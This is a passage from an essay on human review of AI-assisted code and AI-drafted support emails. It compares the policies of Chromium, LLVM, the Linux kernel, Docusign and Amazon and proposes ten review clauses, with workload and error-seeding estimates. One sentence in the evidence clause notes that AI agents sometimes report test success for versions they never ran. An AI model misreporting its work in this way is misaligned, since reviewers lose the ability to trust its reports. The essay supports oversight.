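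On these accounts, senior sign-off might have prevented one of the three outages. This is a harsh test of the rule, since nobody publishes the faults that senior engineers catch before release. But the rule would also give a few senior engineers a lot of reading. If six junior and mid-level engineers each submit eight AI-assisted changes a week, their two senior colleagues have 48 changes to read. At half an hour per change, split evenly, each senior engineer would spend 12 hours a week on review.

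### What other organisations demand

Chromium, LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers) and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) have published policies on AI-assisted contributions. The kernel's rules are in two documents, *AI Coding Assistants* and *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. Docusign's chief technology officer described the company's rules in an interview for IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)*.

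| Organisation | What the submitter must do | Who reviews or approves | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, as reported and denied | Get sign-off if junior or mid-level | A senior engineer | Not reported |
| Chromium | Understand every change, answer questions and flag AI-assisted parts they are unsure of | Two committers, the developers trusted to approve code, one of whom may be the author | Loss of committer status, then a ban |
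| Docusign | Prove that tests ran before review, and label AI-made changes | Human reviewers, helped by an AI reviewer | Not reported |
| Linux kernel | Review all AI-written code, sign it personally and disclose the use of AI | The maintainer of that part of the code | Rejection without detailed review |
| LLVM | Read everything before asking for review, label substantial AI content and answer questions | The project's maintainers | A request to justify the change, then a locked discussion |

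The open-source policies make the author the first reviewer. LLVM's maintainers call a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project, and they say people who send unread AI output shift their own work onto maintainers. LLVM also bans agents that act in the project without human approval, and forbids using AI on the easy problems it reserves for newcomers to learn from.

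Chromium's requirement to understand a change applies whether or not AI helped. If a person comments on an agent's change, the person who runs the agent must reply. This makes it harder for a submitter to leave the whole discussion to the agent.

The kernel project asks for more evidence. An AI assistant that finds a nontrivial bug must try to produce a reproducer, a way to trigger the bug on demand. It must then write a fix, test it and state what it could not build or test. The document's stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports.

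Docusign's mutation testing checks whether tests catch changes to the code. Software makes small changes to the code and reruns the tests to check whether any fail. If it deleted the idempotency key from the payment function described earlier, both of the agent's tests would still pass, which would show that no test covers the key.

Rules like these are still uncommon. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, of which 118 had an AI policy. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

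There is also little evidence that the policies work. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) says that the developer who promised to write down the kernel's rule did not commit to enforcing it. Another study cited by Rahman and colleagues found more disclosure and fuller review discussions in projects with an explicit policy, but projects that already took review seriously may have been more likely to adopt one.

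Unlike a volunteer project, a company also needs clauses that give reviewers time and let them refuse a change without being penalized. A volunteer maintainer can leave a stranger's change unread for a month, but an employee whose manager is waiting for the change usually can't.

### Why "review carefully" fails

If a company's only rule is "Review AI-made work carefully before release," an approver doesn't know which cases to check or how long to spend. After a failure, her manager can treat any missed error as proof of carelessness, and she can't show otherwise.

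She may also believe she has followed the rule when she hasn't, as some participants in the eye-tracking experiment described earlier may have done.

A useful clause names an action that a colleague can check afterwards. For payment code, it might read, "Work out what the customer pays if the provider takes the money but its reply is lost, and write the amount in your approval." A colleague can then check that the amount is there and correct. A fixed list of such instructions will miss dangers that nobody foresaw, so the approver should also have to name one danger that isn't on the list.

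### Ten clauses

The clauses below are a starting point, and nobody has tested them as a set.

> *Scope.* This rule covers every change to the listed systems and every message that contains a promise to a customer, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

Limiting the rule to AI-made work would have exempted very little at the company He and colleagues studied, where about 90% of changes carried an AI label. It would also give submitters a reason to leave the label off. Software can detect which systems a change touches, and a company can choose which systems the rule covers by estimating when the benefits of reading a change justify the effort. It can exempt spelling corrections and automatic reformatting, as the kernel's rules do.

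> *Owner.* One named employee directed the work, has read all of it and will answer questions about it after release.

The owner of each piece of work should be the submitter, who knows what she asked for. Naming a whole team lets each member assume that someone else has read the work. The owner can still ask a colleague who knows one part better. If she leaves, her manager names a new owner within two weeks.

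> *Evidence.* The submitter supplies the original request, the results of tests on the exact version under review, and a list of what nobody has tested.

Including test results with a change takes the submitter a few minutes and can save the reviewer much more time. The company's own test system should produce the results, because AI agents sometimes report success for a version they never ran. The LLVM project strongly recommends that people write their own descriptions of a change, which forces them to think about what the change does.

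> *Approver.* Someone other than the submitter approves the work, from a list of people who know that system.

A company should choose approvers by their experience with the system, even though choosing by rank is simpler. A junior engineer who has worked with the payment provider may know more about its keys than a senior colleague who hasn't. Chromium lets the author count as one of two reviewers, but for listed systems a company should still require one approver who had no part in the work, and an AI reviewer's approval should not count. If only one person knows a system, the company has to train someone else.

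> *Size.* A change to a listed system may have at most 200 changed lines, not counting generated files, unless the approver agrees to more in advance.

Reviewing 200 lines takes 26 minutes at the pace allowed in the eye-tracking experiment. The exception is for changes that make sense only as a whole.

> *Time.* Each approver has a fixed number of hours a week for review, and their manager removes other work to make room. When those hours run out, any remaining changes wait.

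Without this clause, a manager can enforce all the others and still get silent approvals. The clause does cause visible delays, which sales staff may complain about.

> *Refusal.* An approver may return work or say that they cannot judge it, but must give a reason in either case. A manager who wants to release the work anyway must approve it in their own name.

A manager who disagrees may be right, so the clause lets them act and moves accountability to the person who made the decision. The company must not count returned work against an approver, because the approver's duty is fair only if they are truly able to refuse.

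> *Emergencies.* During an outage, the engineer on call may act alone to restore the previous version. New code needs one approver, and a second person reviews it by the end of the next working day.

If the rule has no faster route for emergencies, people will skip review when a fault stops customers from paying. Restoring an earlier version is usually safer than writing new code under pressure, because the earlier version has already run in production, but it can still fail if somebody has changed the database since. The company should count how often people use the emergency route, because a team that uses it every week is either avoiding review or releasing too many faults.

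> *Records.* The approver records the version, the cases they traced and anything they did not check. The company's tools record whether AI helped.

Labels that people add by hand are unreliable. The Linux kernel project used to ask contributors to name the AI model they had used. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed cutting the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming products gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. In the discussion of this proposal, Jonathan Corbet wrote that at least one maintainer had been removing the labels. A company with incomplete labels can't tell whether AI-made changes fail more often than others.

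> *Consequences.* Nobody faces discipline for an error they missed after doing the required checks. Anyone who records a check they did not do gets a warning, and after a second false record they lose the right to approve work. This clause also applies to managers who take away review time.

If reviewers can lose their approval rights for missing an error in good faith, they have a reason to hide errors. Chromium reserves its harshest penalties for people who submit code they don't understand, rather than people who make mistakes. An employee who loses the right to approve could regain it by passing a comprehension audit. For ordinary breaches by a submitter, returning the work unread is enough, as Linux kernel maintainers are allowed to do.

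### The rule at a billing company

The billing company from the earlier examples ships payment code and sends support emails that an AI system drafts. It could fill in the clauses like this:

| Clause | Payment code | Support emails |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anything that charges, refunds or calculates a fee | Any reply that states an amount, a date or a promise |
| Owner | The engineer who directed the agent | The employee who sends the reply |
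| Evidence | Results of the lost-reply and repeated-charge tests, and a list of untested cases | A link to the payment record or policy section behind each claim |
| Approver | One of four payment engineers, but never the submitter | The sender for refunds of duplicate charges, and the billing manager for other compensation |
| Size | 200 changed lines | Up to 25 customers for the same wording, beyond which the billing manager reads it too |
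| Time | Five hours a week per approver, at 45 minutes a change | Five minutes a reply, which the company allows for in its targets |
| Refusal | Return the change with a question or a failing test | Discard the draft and write a new reply, with no target for drafts used |
| Emergencies | Restore the previous version, then find an approver for any new code | Send a short reply that acknowledges the problem and promises nothing |
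| Records | Version, cases traced and parts not checked | Sources opened, and who agreed to any compensation |
| Consequences | After a second false record, loss of approval rights | After a second false record, a colleague checks that employee's promises for three months |

The emails are an exception to the usual rule that submitters can't approve their own work. Having a second person read every routine refund email would cost more than it saved, and the sender can check the payment record himself. The billing manager reads only the replies that commit the company to something unusual.

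The company should check that its approvers have enough time for the reviews before it announces the rule. Four payment engineers with five hours each have 20 hours a week, enough for 26 changes. If their colleagues start submitting 35 a week, nine will be left over each week. Reading all 35 would take a little over 26 hours, so the company would need two more approvers or fewer changes.

The emails need the same check. If the company sends 240 such replies a week, checking each one for five minutes takes 20 hours, or two and a half hours for each of eight employees. If a support employee's target leaves two minutes per reply, he will have to miss the target or skip the check.

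### Measures that people can game

In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets can do harm, though he says they still correlate well, for now, with the results that matter. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Amazon employees had reportedly run AI agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of AI use. Amazon dropped the leaderboard in May. People can game review measures in similar ways, so a company should use several and keep them out of individual performance ratings.

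The substantive review share is the proportion of changes with a written comment. Reviewers can raise it by writing "looks good" on everything, so somebody should read 20 comments a month and count only those that question what the code does. A fall can be harmless if better tests catch the problems that reviewers used to comment on. The billing company might investigate if the share for payment code drops by a third. If the approvers are short of time, the company should make fewer changes until it has more approvers.

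Comparing approval time with the length of a change can reveal approvals that were too fast for a full reading. An engineer who approves 200 lines four minutes after opening them has covered 50 lines a minute, compared with about eight in the eye-tracking experiment. The company could flag any approval faster than 30 lines a minute. A long approval time doesn't show that the reviewer read the change, because they may have just left the page open. If the software flags more than a tenth of payment approvals in a month, the company should accept fewer payment changes the next month.

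Escaped errors are the closest measure of harm to customers. Teams can lower the recorded count by classing a fault as "customer confusion" or by not recording it at all, so the billing company should count errors using sources that approvers don't control, such as refunds, complaints and the daily comparison of charges with invoices. It should track the total as well as the rate, because the total can rise with output even if the rate stays the same.

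Some errors take months to appear, so a low error count for last month is weak evidence that few errors were released. But a single case of a customer being charged twice is enough reason to hold further payment changes until someone finds out which check missed it.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

None of those measures counts the errors that are still hidden. A company can estimate that number by planting known errors among the real ones and seeing what share of them reviewers catch. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by releasing marked fish and seeing what share turns up in a later catch.

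Suppose the billing company plants 20 errors in payment changes over three months. Reviewers catch 12 of them, which is 60%. In the same period they find nine real errors. If seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones, those nine are also about 60% of the total:

real errors ≈ real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors caught = 9 × 20 ÷ 12 = 15

So reviewers probably missed about six.

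That estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 planted errors. At 95% confidence, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the number of missed errors could be as low as two or as high as 16. The figures are too imprecise to judge one person, since a reviewer who catches three of five planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The assumption that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones matters just as much. People who plant errors tend to choose ones they can describe easily, such as a wrong sign in a sum. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 45% of real ones, there were 20 real errors and reviewers missed 11. Errors that reviewers have missed before are better ones to plant. In payment code, the company could plant a fault that creates a new idempotency key for each attempt. In emails, it could plant a refund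 date that is too early or delete the answer to one of the customer's questions.

Planting errors also makes them more common, and people catch a larger share of errors when they see them often. In this example, about one change in 20 would normally contain an error, and the planted ones raise that to about one in ten. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of errors when none are planted.

An engineer outside the team should plant errors in copies of real changes, and the release software must block those copies even if someone approves them. Approvers should know that the company does this, but not when. Reviewing 20 of these copies at 45 minutes each takes 15 of the 260 hours that the four approvers have in three months, or about 6%.

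Approvers can inflate the catch rate by warning one another about planted errors or by returning everything that looks slightly odd, so the company should also count how often they return sound work. The person planting the errors can also inflate the rate by choosing easy ones before a report to senior managers.

A single bad result may be due to chance. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors on average will still catch eight or fewer out of 20 about 6% of the time. If their catch rate has fallen to 40%, this will happen about 60% of the time. It is therefore reasonable for the company to cut the number of payment changes when reviewers catch eight or fewer, while it finds out why.

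The remedy depends on why the reviewers missed the errors. If they were rushing through a long queue, the company needs more reviewers or permanently lower output. If they took the full 45 minutes and still missed the errors, more reviewers with the same training would probably miss many of them too. In that case, the company should write tests for those errors and have someone who knows the payment provider show the approvers how each one works.
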